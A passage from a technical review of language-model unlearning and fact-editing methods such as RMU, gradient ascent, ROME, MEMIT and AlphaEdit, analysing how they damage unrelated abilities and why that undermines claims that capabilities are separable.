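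A second set of experiments, on less dangerous subjects, has a similar problem. Li and colleagues used RMU to unlearn physics, law or economics from textbooks, and tested a related subject in each case: mathematics for physics, jurisprudence for law and econometrics for economics. Unlearning physics greatly lowered the physics scores but changed the mathematics and overall MMLU scores only a little. However, Li and colleagues had removed most equations and exercises from the textbooks when preparing the forget set, so it contained little mathematics. The mathematics scores might therefore have held up even if the model's abilities in physics and mathematics are closely connected.

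### Why gradient ascent damages unrelated text

Ordinary training slows down by itself. When a model gives probability $p$ to the correct next token, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so the updates shrink as the model learns. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the updates, so they grow to full strength as $p$ falls toward zero and stay there. The loss $-\log p$ also has no upper limit, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that the model can keep raising the loss either by lowering the correct token's score or by raising the scores of other tokens. Raising the other scores is one way to end up with a model that writes nonsense.

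*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that when gradient ascent was used on its own, the model's usefulness soon dropped to zero and its output turned to gibberish. Even forgetting improved only briefly before getting worse again. The paper calls this catastrophic collapse and finds that the model can move away from its starting point at a constant rate per step. The paper's own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), trains the model to disfavor the forget-set answers, and the model drifts more slowly. Lizzo and Heck note that NPO becomes gradient ascent at one extreme of its settings.

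The damage to other text has a simple first-order formula. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, consider a single step of gradient ascent on a forget set $F$, with step size $\eta$. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the loss on $F$, which is a list of how much that loss would rise for a small increase in each weight, and let $g_D$ be the same list for some other text $D$. The loss on $D$ then changes by approximately

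$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$$

where the brackets mean multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results. If the two texts depend on different weights, the sum is near zero and $D$ is safe. If they depend on the same weights in the same way, $D$ gets worse along with $F$. The formula holds for one small step, and a full run takes many, but it explains why the loss can spread so far, since all English text depends on some shared machinery for grammar and common words.

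Kim and colleagues then tested what happens when the forget set contains things the model never knew. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and a model that had memorized some of the answers. After 60 steps on memorized facts about 20 of the authors, the probability of the correct answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for the facts in the forget set. It fell to 0.624 for other memorized facts about the same 20 authors and to 0.658 for facts about different authors. Because the loss on other facts about the targeted authors was only slightly larger than the loss on facts about different authors, most of it looks like general decay.

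Kim and colleagues also added facts that the model had never seen to the forget set. This barely improved forgetting (0.292 instead of 0.312), but the score on facts about other authors fell to 0.412. The model had no knowledge of the added facts to erase, so the extra updates only did harm. The same thing may have happened in the WMDP experiments. Zephyr-7B scored 42.9 percent on cybersecurity, which corresponds to knowing about a quarter of the answers after correcting for guessing. The cybersecurity forget set, which Li and colleagues collected from GitHub, probably included a good deal that the model had never learned, and LLMU would have been doing gradient ascent on that material too.

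The case for gradient ascent was never very strong. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), which introduced LLMU, acknowledges that other researchers consider the approach coarse, but argues that language models have enough capacity to tolerate an operation that would wreck a small classifier. The results in the WMDP table count against this argument, subject to the caveats about how Li and colleagues ran the method. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the final weights depend on the whole path of training, so gradient ascent from those weights does not retrace the steps by which the model learned a particular text.

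Adding a retain set may not prevent collateral loss. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) tests Llama 3.1 as it unlearns material in successive rounds. With plain gradient ascent, MMLU was 58.2 percent after the first round and 31.0 percent after the fifth. Gradient Difference, a variant that also trains on text to be retained, kept MMLU stable, but MT-Bench fell from 8.03 to 4.94 between the fourth and fifth rounds, a loss that MMLU alone would have missed.

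Another method in the same comparison, which subtracts a set of weight changes, reduced the MMLU score to exactly zero by the tenth round. Zero is far below the score expected from guessing, so the model had almost certainly stopped producing answers the scorer could parse, and a large part of the decline can't have been loss of knowledge. Smaller losses are more typical of a single run. In *PreUnlearn* (2026), for instance, gradient ascent lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores by between 2.9 and 9.3 points on three sets of questions based on Wikitext passages.

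Methods that steer activations avoid the worst collateral loss because their forget loss has a minimum. RMU's forget term reaches its minimum when the activations on hazardous text equal $c\,u$, and its gradient shrinks as they approach that value. The retain term keeps activations on other text close to their original values at the same layer. The model can then process text that doesn't resemble the forget set almost as it did before, which is why MT-Bench scores barely change.

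The finite target protects the model, and steering alone would not guarantee that protection. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* that steering activations as far as possible from their original values has no limit unless something restricts the size of the update. They instead pull the activations toward a definite point on the opposite side, which gives the problem a unique solution once they add a small penalty on large updates.

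### Newer models and methods

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They applied 12 unlearning methods to four models, from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen3-32B, and compared hazardous text, harmless text from the same fields, and Wikitext. One measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

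On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU multiplied perplexity by about 10,000 on the hazardous text and by about 100 on harmless text from the same fields. It did not change perplexity on Wikitext, but this offers limited reassurance because Wikitext is the retain set in Li and colleagues' version of RMU, which means the method trains the model to preserve its behavior on that text.

The other two numbers are far too large to be explained by a loss of knowledge alone. Most of the words in a biology paper are ordinary English, and a model with no knowledge of viruses could still predict many of them. If the original perplexity was around 10, a 10,000-fold increase would bring it to about 100,000, close to the perplexity of picking tokens at random from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of roughly 128,000. RMU seems to have removed the model's ability to process these texts at all, and part of its ability to process harmless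 texts on similar subjects. This supports the second explanation of the virology scores but doesn't rule out the first, since the model could have lost knowledge as well.

The extent of the damage on harmless text may depend on the model and the settings. Li and colleagues found that in Yi-34B, activations on harmless biology and computing text stayed about the same size as in the original model.

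Ataee and Triantafillou also measure how strongly a model's predictions on a text depend on each weight, and how much that pattern shifts after unlearning. For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 7.05 percent on hazardous text, 6.04 percent on harmless text from the same fields and 0.24 percent on Wikitext. They classify this as partially localized because the shift was larger on the hazardous text than on the related harmless text. That label is generous, because the margins of error for those two figures are 0.32 and 1.19 points, so their ranges overlap. Adaptive-RMU, a variant of the method, shifted the harmless text slightly more than the hazardous text. Three other methods caused almost no shift on any of the texts. The same method can also be classified differently on another model or benchmark, so a figure for collateral loss on Llama can't be assumed to hold for Qwen.

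The failure to separate neighbours is unsurprising given how RMU works. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing activations regardless of which features they encode, a particular problem where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap.

*SHRED* (2026) checks whether the answers to WMDP questions can be found in the benchmark's forget sets by searching for any long keyword from each correct answer. It found at least one match for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences of vocabulary. A method that forgot only what is in the cybersecurity forget set should therefore leave many of the questions answerable. CUT lowers the cybersecurity score to 24.9, so it must be removing much more than the content of the texts it trained on. That is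 desirable for safety, and Li and colleagues wanted methods that generalize from a limited sample. For an experimenter, though, it means that some of the fall on the *target* test may come from the same broad disturbance that lowers the computer security score in MMLU.

Papers on several newer methods report small overall losses. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 43.10 to 26.47 percent, while MMLU fell from 58.90 to 58.05. This 0.85-point loss is slightly smaller than the 1.5-point loss with CUT, but CUT was also used to remove biology knowledge. The newer method also required a search for the best layer and strength on the new model. If such a search takes MMLU into account, the reported loss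 is the smallest found rather than a typical one.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, trace a model's unsupported claims to particular neurons and turn those neurons down. On the economics version of Li and colleagues' textbook task, the economics score fell to 14.2, with MMLU at 57.2. A model that had lost its knowledge of economics would guess and score about 25 percent, and with hundreds of questions the gap is much too large to be bad luck. If 14.2 is ordinary accuracy, either the model is avoiding the right answers, which requires some information about what they are, or it often fails to give a valid answer. Zhang and colleagues count this score as the strongest forgetting in their comparison, although it is lower than a model that never learned economics would get.

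Li and colleagues also looked for leftover knowledge inside the RMU models by training linear probes on the activations at every layer. The probes did only slightly better than chance at recovering WMDP answers. But researchers have been able to recover some of the knowledge reported as removed, for example through further fine-tuning.

The method of Wang and colleagues tries to prevent collateral loss by construction. They first record the model's activations on text to be retained, and here they include harmless academic papers from the hazardous fields as well as general text like Wikitext. Then they find the directions in which those activations have almost no component, and let $N$ be the projection onto these directions. If $H_R$ holds the activations on the retained text and $E$ is an update confined to those directions, then

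$$\lVert E H_R\rVert \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert E\rVert$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A smaller $\gamma$ gives a tighter guarantee that the activations on retained text stay where they were at that layer.

The same projection also limits forgetting. If $H_F$ denotes the activations on hazardous text, the update changes them by $E N H_F$, so it can only affect the part of $H_F$ that lies outside the directions the retained text uses. If there is no such part, $N H_F = 0$ and no permitted update has any effect on them. Raising $\gamma$ frees more directions for forgetting but weakens the protection for everything else.

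## Collateral loss after editing facts

Editing one fact almost always affects others, even though editing seems more precise than unlearning because it may change only one matrix in one layer.

### How one edit spreads

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the editing method ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network made of two matrices with a simple nonlinear step between them. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, $W$, as a lookup table. The first half of the network turns the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", into a list of numbers called a key, $k$. Multiplying the key by $W$ gives another list, the value $v = Wk$, which carries facts about the subject to later layers.

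To move the tower to Rome, ROME first computes the tower's key $k_*$, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the tower's name. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Rome". Finally, it replaces $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Here $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, so $C$ records which directions keys commonly take. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$.

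Multiplying it by any other key $k$ shows what happens to the rest of the table:

$$\hat W k - Wk = r(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad r(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Every other key receives the same change as the tower's key, scaled by its overlap $r(k)$. The overlap is 1 for the tower's key. For any other key, it is zero only if that key is exactly perpendicular to the tower's key after weighting by $C^{-1}$, which would be a coincidence.

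In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, so $r(k)$ is the cosine of the angle between them. If the Louvre's key has a cosine of 0.6 with the tower's, the Louvre's value receives 60 percent of the change meant for the tower. This pushes the model's answer for the Louvre toward Rome, though the model may still place it in Paris because later layers can tolerate some error.

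The weighting can reduce or increase the overlap. Suppose each key has only two numbers, with the tower at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the Louvre at $(1, 0)$, so the cosine is again 0.6. If $C$ has a 4 for the first direction and a 1 for the second, the overlap falls to 0.21. Swapping the 4 and the 1 raises it to 1.15, so the Louvre's value changes more than the tower's. ROME protects keys that point in common directions by allowing larger changes to the values of keys that point in rarer ones.

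Another editor could not avoid the problem by choosing a cleverer change to the same matrix. Of all the changes that give $k_*$ its new value exactly, ROME's causes the smallest total squared disturbance to the sampled keys. That minimum is

$$\frac{\lVert v_* - Wk_*\rVert^2}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

which is above zero whenever the edit changes anything, provided that the sampled keys span every direction. In Woodward's terms, the edit breaks condition M4 for a test that asks about the Louvre. The Louvre's value moves because its key resembles the tower's, and it would move even if no later layer used the new fact about the tower.

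Other facts about the tower are even more at risk. ROME computes the key from the subject's name and the text before it, so "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" produce the same key, and their overlap is 1. When ROME searches for $v_*$, it partly compensates by penalising changes in how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", but this penalty does not directly cover who designed the tower.

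### What a single edit does in practice

Meng and colleagues tested this with CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts to insert into a model. After each edit, they asked the model about other subjects that shared the original answer and counted how often it still gave the true answer a higher probability than the inserted one. This neighbour score fell from 78.1 to 75.4 percent in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and from 83.0 to 78.9 percent in GPT-J (6 billion). Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact lowered GPT-J's score to 10.3 percent.

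On zsRE, a set of factual questions, ROME left GPT-2 XL's accuracy on unrelated facts at 24.2 percent. Meng and colleagues consider unrelated facts a poor test of damage, because an edit is most likely to affect related subjects.

In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing one fact about a subject changed a model's answers about the subject's other attributes. After a single ROME edit, Llama-2-7B gave the same answer as before to only 59.2 percent of these questions, and Mistral-7B to 62.8 percent. Some of the changes may be harmless rewording, since the test required an exact match. Still, the results fit the overlap formula, which predicts the most damage to facts about the same subject, less to facts about its neighbours and hardly any to unrelated facts.

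Some changes in a model's other outputs are legitimate consequences of the edit. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This is false, but it is a reasonable guess about a famous medical researcher, so testing the model on Curie's achievements would partly measure the intended change.

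A single edit may also do damage that automatic scores don't detect. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare text from models with 50 different edits. The volunteers found text from models edited with ROME somewhat less fluent than text from models edited with a constrained form of fine-tuning, although the automatic fluency scores were nearly the same.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced its successor, MEMIT, which can insert thousands of facts together and spreads the edit over several layers. For GPT-J, according to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), these are layers 3 to 8, with $C$ estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikitext. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that both methods aim to store the new facts and preserve the old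 ones, but that MEMIT drops ROME's requirement that each new value be exact. At each layer, MEMIT balances error on the new facts against disturbance to the old ones.

For a single fact in a single layer, this relaxation doesn't make the edit more selective. If $C_0$ is $C$ multiplied by the weight that MEMIT gives to preserving old facts, another key moves by

$$\frac{k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k}{1 + k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

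The extra 1 in the denominator shrinks the intended change and the spillover by the same factor, so the ratio of the Louvre's change to the tower's is the same as under ROME.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to remove the spillover by projection, much as Wang and colleagues do for unlearning. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys to preserve, and let $P$ be the projection onto the directions that none of them use. AlphaEdit allows only updates of the form $\tilde\Delta P$. Since $PK_0 = 0$,

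$$(W + \tilde\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the value of every preserved key stays exactly as it was, however large the update. Further penalties discourage large updates and interference with earlier edits.

In the example with a cosine of 0.6, AlphaEdit could protect the Louvre completely by using only the part of the tower's key that is perpendicular to the Louvre's. That part has length 0.8, so the update must be stronger to produce the same change for the tower. AlphaEdit thus moves some of the damage from protected keys to unprotected ones: a third landmark whose key lay exactly in that perpendicular direction would receive 125 percent of the tower's change if the edit were exact, compared with 80 percent under ROME.

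The guarantee therefore covers the edited matrix's output for the keys in $K_0$ and their linear combinations. It doesn't cover a fact whose key was missing from the sample. It also doesn't guarantee the model's answer to every question about a protected subject, because later layers combine that subject's value with those of other words in the sentence. AlphaEdit shares the limits of Wang and colleagues' projection. It can't edit a fact whose key lies entirely in the protected directions, and even its protection of $K_0$ is approximate because it uses a cutoff to decide which directions count as unused.

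In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested how far this protection extends. They inserted 2,000 CounterFact edits into three models in batches of 100. The edits succeeded more than 99 percent of the time in every model, but neighbour scores fell from 89.5 to 69.0 in Llama3-8B, from 78.1 to 66.1 in GPT2-XL and from 83.4 to 75.7 in GPT-J. Scores on the less closely related zsRE questions did not fall.

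The method worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma2-2B, where only 45 percent of edits succeeded and the neighbour score still fell from 86.1 to 55.2. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a step in Gemma that rescales the feed-forward network's output, which AlphaEdit's equations do not account for.

### Damage to general abilities

Small shifts add up over many edits to the same model. Suppose an unrelated key has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 edited keys, and every edit makes an equally large change. The total shift for the unrelated key is about half of one full edit if the changes point in unrelated directions, because they partly cancel, and five full edits if they all point the same way.

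*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports how much ROME edits changed the weights of GPT-2 XL. Fifteen edits moved the weights about seven times as far from their original values as one edit did. If the edits had been equal in size, they would have moved the weights about four times as far in unrelated directions and 15 times as far in the same direction. One edit changed 10 percent of the entries in the edited matrix by more than 17.1 percent of their original size, and 15 edits changed 52.2 percent of the entries by more than that amount.

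Gu and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and two other editors on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-1 7B and LLaMA-2 7B. They measured performance on eight tasks that didn't depend on the edited facts, including arithmetic, summarization, sentiment analysis and question answering. With ROME, performance fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated. MEMIT usually did more damage when it inserted more facts at once. KN (Knowledge Neurons), which looks for neurons linked to a fact and changes their weights, had the worst result. A single KN edit altered less than 1 percent of LLaMA-1's parameters but brought its performance close to zero on all eight tasks.

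Gu and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting. In their view, the editor changes the weights so much to fit the new facts that the model does worse at everything else. To prevent this, they propose RECT (RElative Change in weighT), which keeps the 40 percent of entries in each update that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest of the update to zero.

RECT kept over 94 percent of the unmodified editors' success at inserting facts and answering paraphrased questions about them, and it preserved general abilities better on most tasks. It did better than keeping a random 40 percent of entries, so its choice of entries matters. Keeping only 20 percent could hurt the edits.

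These results support the claim that unnecessary weight changes cause much of the damage, but they don't show that overfitting is the right explanation. The overlap formula predicts losses even for an edit that doesn't overfit. RECT also did not solve the problem for sentiment analysis, and Gu and colleagues leave open whether it works for larger numbers of edits.

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) followed the decline in more detail by inserting CounterFact facts one after another and testing the model along the way. These are the scores for Llama2-7B, in percent. GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, BBH contains difficult reasoning tasks, and CSQA contains five-option commonsense questions.

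| Edits | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 14.4 | 40.0 | 59.2 |
| ROME, 1 | 45.8 | 15.3 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| ROME, 20 | 44.2 | 14.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 |
| ROME, 50 | 27.0 | 4.2 | 28.4 | 20.3 |
| ROME, 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT, 100 | 44.3 | 9.9 | 37.7 | 53.7 |
| MEMIT, 500 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After 50 ROME edits, the model did little better than guessing on MMLU and CSQA. After 100, it apparently stopped giving usable answers. Li, Liu and colleagues call this the muting effect. In their runs of 10,000 edits, models responded to any input with an empty string or random characters.

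Llama2-7B correctly calculated a program's total downloads over three months as 366, and it gave the same answer after 10 ROME edits unrelated to downloads or arithmetic. After 50 such edits, it wrote readable English but answered 9. After 100, it produced no output.

After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama2-7B lost almost a third of its GSM8K score but less than 4 percent of its MMLU score, or about 8 percent after correcting MMLU for guessing. These figures come from Li, Liu and colleagues, who conclude that editing affects different abilities roughly equally. Their conclusion is true of a muted model, but it doesn't fit these results.

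Larger models declined more slowly under ROME, though size made no clear difference under MEMIT. Results also varied greatly between models under PMET, a relative of MEMIT, which left Llama2-7B's MMLU score almost unchanged after 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral-7B's to zero after 20. These tests measured general abilities, not whether the edits had worked, so a score might also have stayed stable because the editor was no longer changing the model much.

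A broken model can even appear to improve. After 100 edits, many models did better on the safety tests, which use multiple-choice and two-way classification questions. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that the disruption caused the higher scores.

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Yang and colleagues argue that a few edits can be enough to make a model collapse. They propose perplexity as a sign of collapse, which has the advantage of not depending on whether the model can still answer in the format of a particular test. Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) discuss the paper in their survey *Editing the Mind of Giants* and report that perplexity rose after consecutive edits in every model and with every weight-changing method tested.

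*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) finds that neighbour scores in GPT-J fall steadily as edits accumulate, but also that one bad edit can disable a model under ROME. MEMIT is more robust to such edits and forgets just over a third as many previously inserted facts as ROME does. An edit could be unusually harmful if its minimum disturbance is large. Under ROME's formula, the disturbance is large when $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$ is small, which happens when the subject's key lies mostly in directions that many other keys also use.

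### Thousands of edits

Liu and colleagues inserted up to 10,000 facts at once into Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. With thousands of edits, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit substantially lowered performance on GSM8K, SST2 (a test of sentiment analysis) and RTE (a test of whether one statement follows from another). The edits themselves also failed more often as their number grew. In Llama-2-7B, AlphaEdit correctly inserted 94.0 percent of 1,000 facts but only 12.1 percent of 10,000, and MEMIT's success rate fell from 78.7 to 38.1 percent.

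Liu and colleagues' own method, LKS (Latent Knowledge Scalpel), inserted 97.9 percent of the 10,000 facts and retained nearly all of Llama-2's general abilities. Like Pan and Wang's refusal filter, it does not change the model's weights. A separate program searches each prompt for the names of edited subjects and, when it finds one, replaces the activations for that name at one layer. Otherwise, the original model runs unchanged. Most arithmetic problems presumably mention no edited subject, so the stable GSM8K score is weak evidence that the model stores arithmetic separately from facts.

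Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's protection also has a limit when edits are made sequentially. They continued to 10,000 edits, whereas the original evaluation stopped at 3,000. General abilities were stable up to 3,000 edits. By 10,000, Llama3-8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. GPT-J declined much less, but its MMLU score was already low before editing.

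Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the directions in which AlphaEdit can write. Their results at 5,000 edits are harder to interpret. All four models they tested preferred the inserted answer to the original in 48 to 50 percent of cases, which is about chance. This could mean that all four had collapsed, but GPT-J was back at 97.8 percent after 10,000 edits, and further editing would not normally repair a broken model. They leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation.

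They also found incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, when the probability-based scores still looked excellent. They could not determine whether the editing or a remaining error in the published code caused this. For now, AlphaEdit's stability at 2,000 edits is well established only for tests that don't require the model to write much.

### One edit and many edits as experiments

A single edit causes much less collateral loss than a long sequence of edits. After one ROME edit, Llama2-7B's MMLU score fell by 0.06 points, a net change of about eight questions out of 14,000. But MMLU detects the effects of a single edit poorly. If the edited fact bears on just one question, an edit that changes only that fact can change the score by at most 0.007 points. The fact may therefore contribute to the abilities MMLU measures even if the score doesn't change.

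Researchers can get around this by testing questions close to the fact and repeating the experiment on fresh copies of the model. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL this way, which let them establish a drop of only 2.7 points in the neighbour score. Because the copies are independent, the results also show how much the side effects vary between facts, and one disastrous edit can't affect the results of the others.

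A sequence of 100 edits produces one heavily altered model. Its scores combine the intended changes, the spillover from each edit, and any damage that appears only once the weights have drifted far enough. The order of the edits may also matter, since an early edit that disables the model would affect every later measurement. Testing after every edit would show when the model collapsed, but separating the causes would require many sequences with different facts in different orders.

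CounterFact mixes facts about cities, professions, languages and other topics, so when 50 edits lower a commonsense score, researchers can't attribute the loss to changes in any one body of knowledge. They could instead edit 50 facts about biology and compare the result with 50 equally large edits to unrelated facts. This would control for damage common to both sets, but biology keys probably overlap more with one another than randomly chosen keys do. The biology edits could therefore do extra damage to other biology facts even if the model never used the edited facts to answer questions about them.

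## Why collateral loss weakens conclusions about separate capabilities

If a score falls after knowledge is removed from a model, researchers usually infer that the tested ability depends on that knowledge, and if the score holds steady, that the two are separate. Collateral loss weakens both inferences, though in different ways.

### When a score falls

Let $X$ be a model's knowledge of hazardous biology and $Y$ its MMLU score. The argument from a fall has three premises:

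1. The procedure reduced $X$.
2. $Y$ fell.
3. Nothing else that affects $Y$ changed, except as a result of the change in $X$.

$Y$ depends on $X$ if three premises are true: the intervention reduced $X$, $Y$ fell, and nothing else changed. Test scores are good evidence that $Y$ fell and fair evidence that $X$ did. The third premise is the weak one because test scores can't establish it.

The argument above leads to a plainly false conclusion in an example from *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), which describes an entry in an unlearning competition. The forget set contained personal details such as email addresses. After unlearning, the model answered a request for one of these addresses with a long row of sixes. The team also wrote 50 common-knowledge questions, modelled on the phrasing of the forget set, such as "What is the capital of France?" The model's score on these fell from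 0.88 to 0.35. The argument would imply that knowing the capital of France depends on knowing strangers' email addresses. The team's better explanation is that the training data was full of digits, so repeating a digit was an easy way for the model to lower its loss, and nothing in the training rewarded a better answer.

This conclusion is so absurd that nobody would be misled. But if the removed and tested knowledge were both biology, readers could easily mistake the same damage for evidence that the tested knowledge depends on the removed knowledge.

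Damage to the answer format is harder to notice than visibly broken output, such as a row of sixes. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares two reasonable ways to read a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The usual method takes the most probable letter. The other ignores the letters and takes the option whose text has the highest probability per token. After fine-tuning meant to bring back the removed knowledge, unlearned models tended to recover their original accuracy when scored by letter but not when scored by text, especially if the unlearning method was NPO.

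In another test, Feng and colleagues put an optimized string of tokens before each hazardous biology question. Accuracy was 53.9 percent when they scored by letter and 26.3 percent when they checked the model's written answers. A researcher would conclude from the first figure that most of the knowledge was still there, and from the second that it was gone.

Refusals cause similar confusion, since a model that declines to answer a question scores nothing even if it knows the answer. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) deals with this by instructing its model, which reads both images and text, to output exactly one letter. The paper also presents each question four times, with every option appearing once in each position, in case unlearning has only made the model prefer a particular letter.

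An intervention can also put a model into internal states that it never enters on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example using a small artificial network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. The network has three units and classifies an input as A if their outputs add up to more than zero. Class A inputs switch on either the first unit or the second, and class B inputs switch on none. When an experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes' activations to a class B input, the network's output changes to A. This could suggest that the experimenter has found how the network normally tells the classes apart. But for one of the two class B inputs, the entire total of 0.5 comes from the third unit, which no natural input switches on, so the output changed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally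 use.

CUT and RMU could have a similar effect, because they produce much larger activations than the upper layers received in ordinary training. Ataee and Triantafillou measured a very large rise in perplexity under RMU, which makes this a serious possibility.

### MMLU points lost per biology point

The WMDP results allow a rough check on whether the fall in MMLU comes from the lost biology. Suppose that each point of hazardous biology lost costs a fixed $\beta$ points on MMLU and that the unlearning methods do no other damage. Then $\Delta Y = \beta\,\Delta X$, and dividing one loss by the other should give the same number for every method. These are the losses for Zephyr-7B, calculated from the scores that Li and colleagues reported with CUT:

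| Method | Biology points lost | Cybersecurity points lost | MMLU points lost | MMLU points lost per biology point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUT | 36.2 | 18.0 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| SCRUB | 20.3 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.24 |
| SSD | 10.3 | 8.9 | 17.0 | 1.65 |
| LLMU | 6.0 | 4.7 | 13.3 | 2.22 |

The ratio for LLMU is more than 50 times the ratio for CUT, so a single fixed effect of hazardous biology can't explain all four results.

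This comparison may understate the gap between the methods. CUT left the biology score at 29.3, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so it may have removed more knowledge than the score reflects. If so, its true ratio would be even lower than 0.04.

The methods also removed cybersecurity knowledge, which might have its own effect on MMLU, but that doesn't explain the results either. CUT caused the largest loss on both tests of hazardous knowledge and the smallest loss on MMLU. Fixed effects from the two losses could produce this pattern only if losing one kind of hazardous knowledge improved the MMLU score.

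A nonlinear effect, in which the first few points of biology matter more than the rest, would fit these scores only if the model regained general knowledge as it lost more biology, which would be strange. MMLU would fall from 58.5 to 45.2 when the model lost 6 points of biology and to 41.5 when it lost 10, then rise to 53.7 at 20 points and 57.0 at 36.

More plausibly, the methods removed different parts of the model's hazardous knowledge, and LLMU happened to remove the parts that matter for MMLU. The table can't rule this out. But this explanation is incompatible with the original argument, which treated hazardous biology as one variable with one effect.

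The figures are also uncertain. LLMU's ratio depends on a small drop in biology, and with 1,520 questions the real drop could plausibly be between 2.5 and 9.5 points, which would put the ratio between 1.4 and 5.3. For SCRUB, a fuller table in the same paper gives slightly different scores, which raise its ratio to 0.30. Even allowing for this, the methods' ratios differ widely. CUT's ratio also varies by model, and is about 0.09 in Yi-34B, roughly twice its value in Zephyr-7B.

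The ratio can also change when the model and the method stay the same. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports results for a method called Max Entropy on Mistral-7B with different forget sets. With the WMDP biology texts, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 67.5 to 38.8 percent, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, fell from 56.8 to 48.5. With another forget set, Textbook-Bio, accuracy on hazardous biology fell only to 48.8, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell to 42.6. The model lost 0.29 TriviaQA points per biology point with the WMDP texts and 0.76 with Textbook-Bio. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could not tell how much the ratio depended on the texts.

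The comparison doesn't show which methods are fat-handed. CUT could affect little beyond its target, or it could do damage elsewhere while something else kept the model's MMLU score up.

### When a score holds steady

The argument from a steady score also has three premises:

1. The procedure reduced $X$.
2. $Y$ did not fall.
3. If $Y$ depended on $X$, $Y$ would have fallen.

When $Y$ holds steady after $X$ is removed, researchers conclude that $Y$ does not depend on $X$, and often go further and call the two capabilities separate. But $Y$ can depend on $X$ and still hold steady if the procedure restores $Y$, the model has another way to reach the same answers, or the test is too insensitive to detect the loss. Researchers may also have chosen to report that run because $Y$ held steady.

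### The retain loss as a second intervention

Most unlearning methods train a model to forget some material while keeping its performance on other text. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general objective as a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, as in CUT. The retain loss is an intervention of its own, because if performance on the retained text begins to fall, it pushes that performance back up, whatever caused the fall.

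A thermostat does the same for the temperature of a house. If someone opens a window in winter, the heating comes on and the temperature may barely change, but that doesn't mean the open window has no effect.

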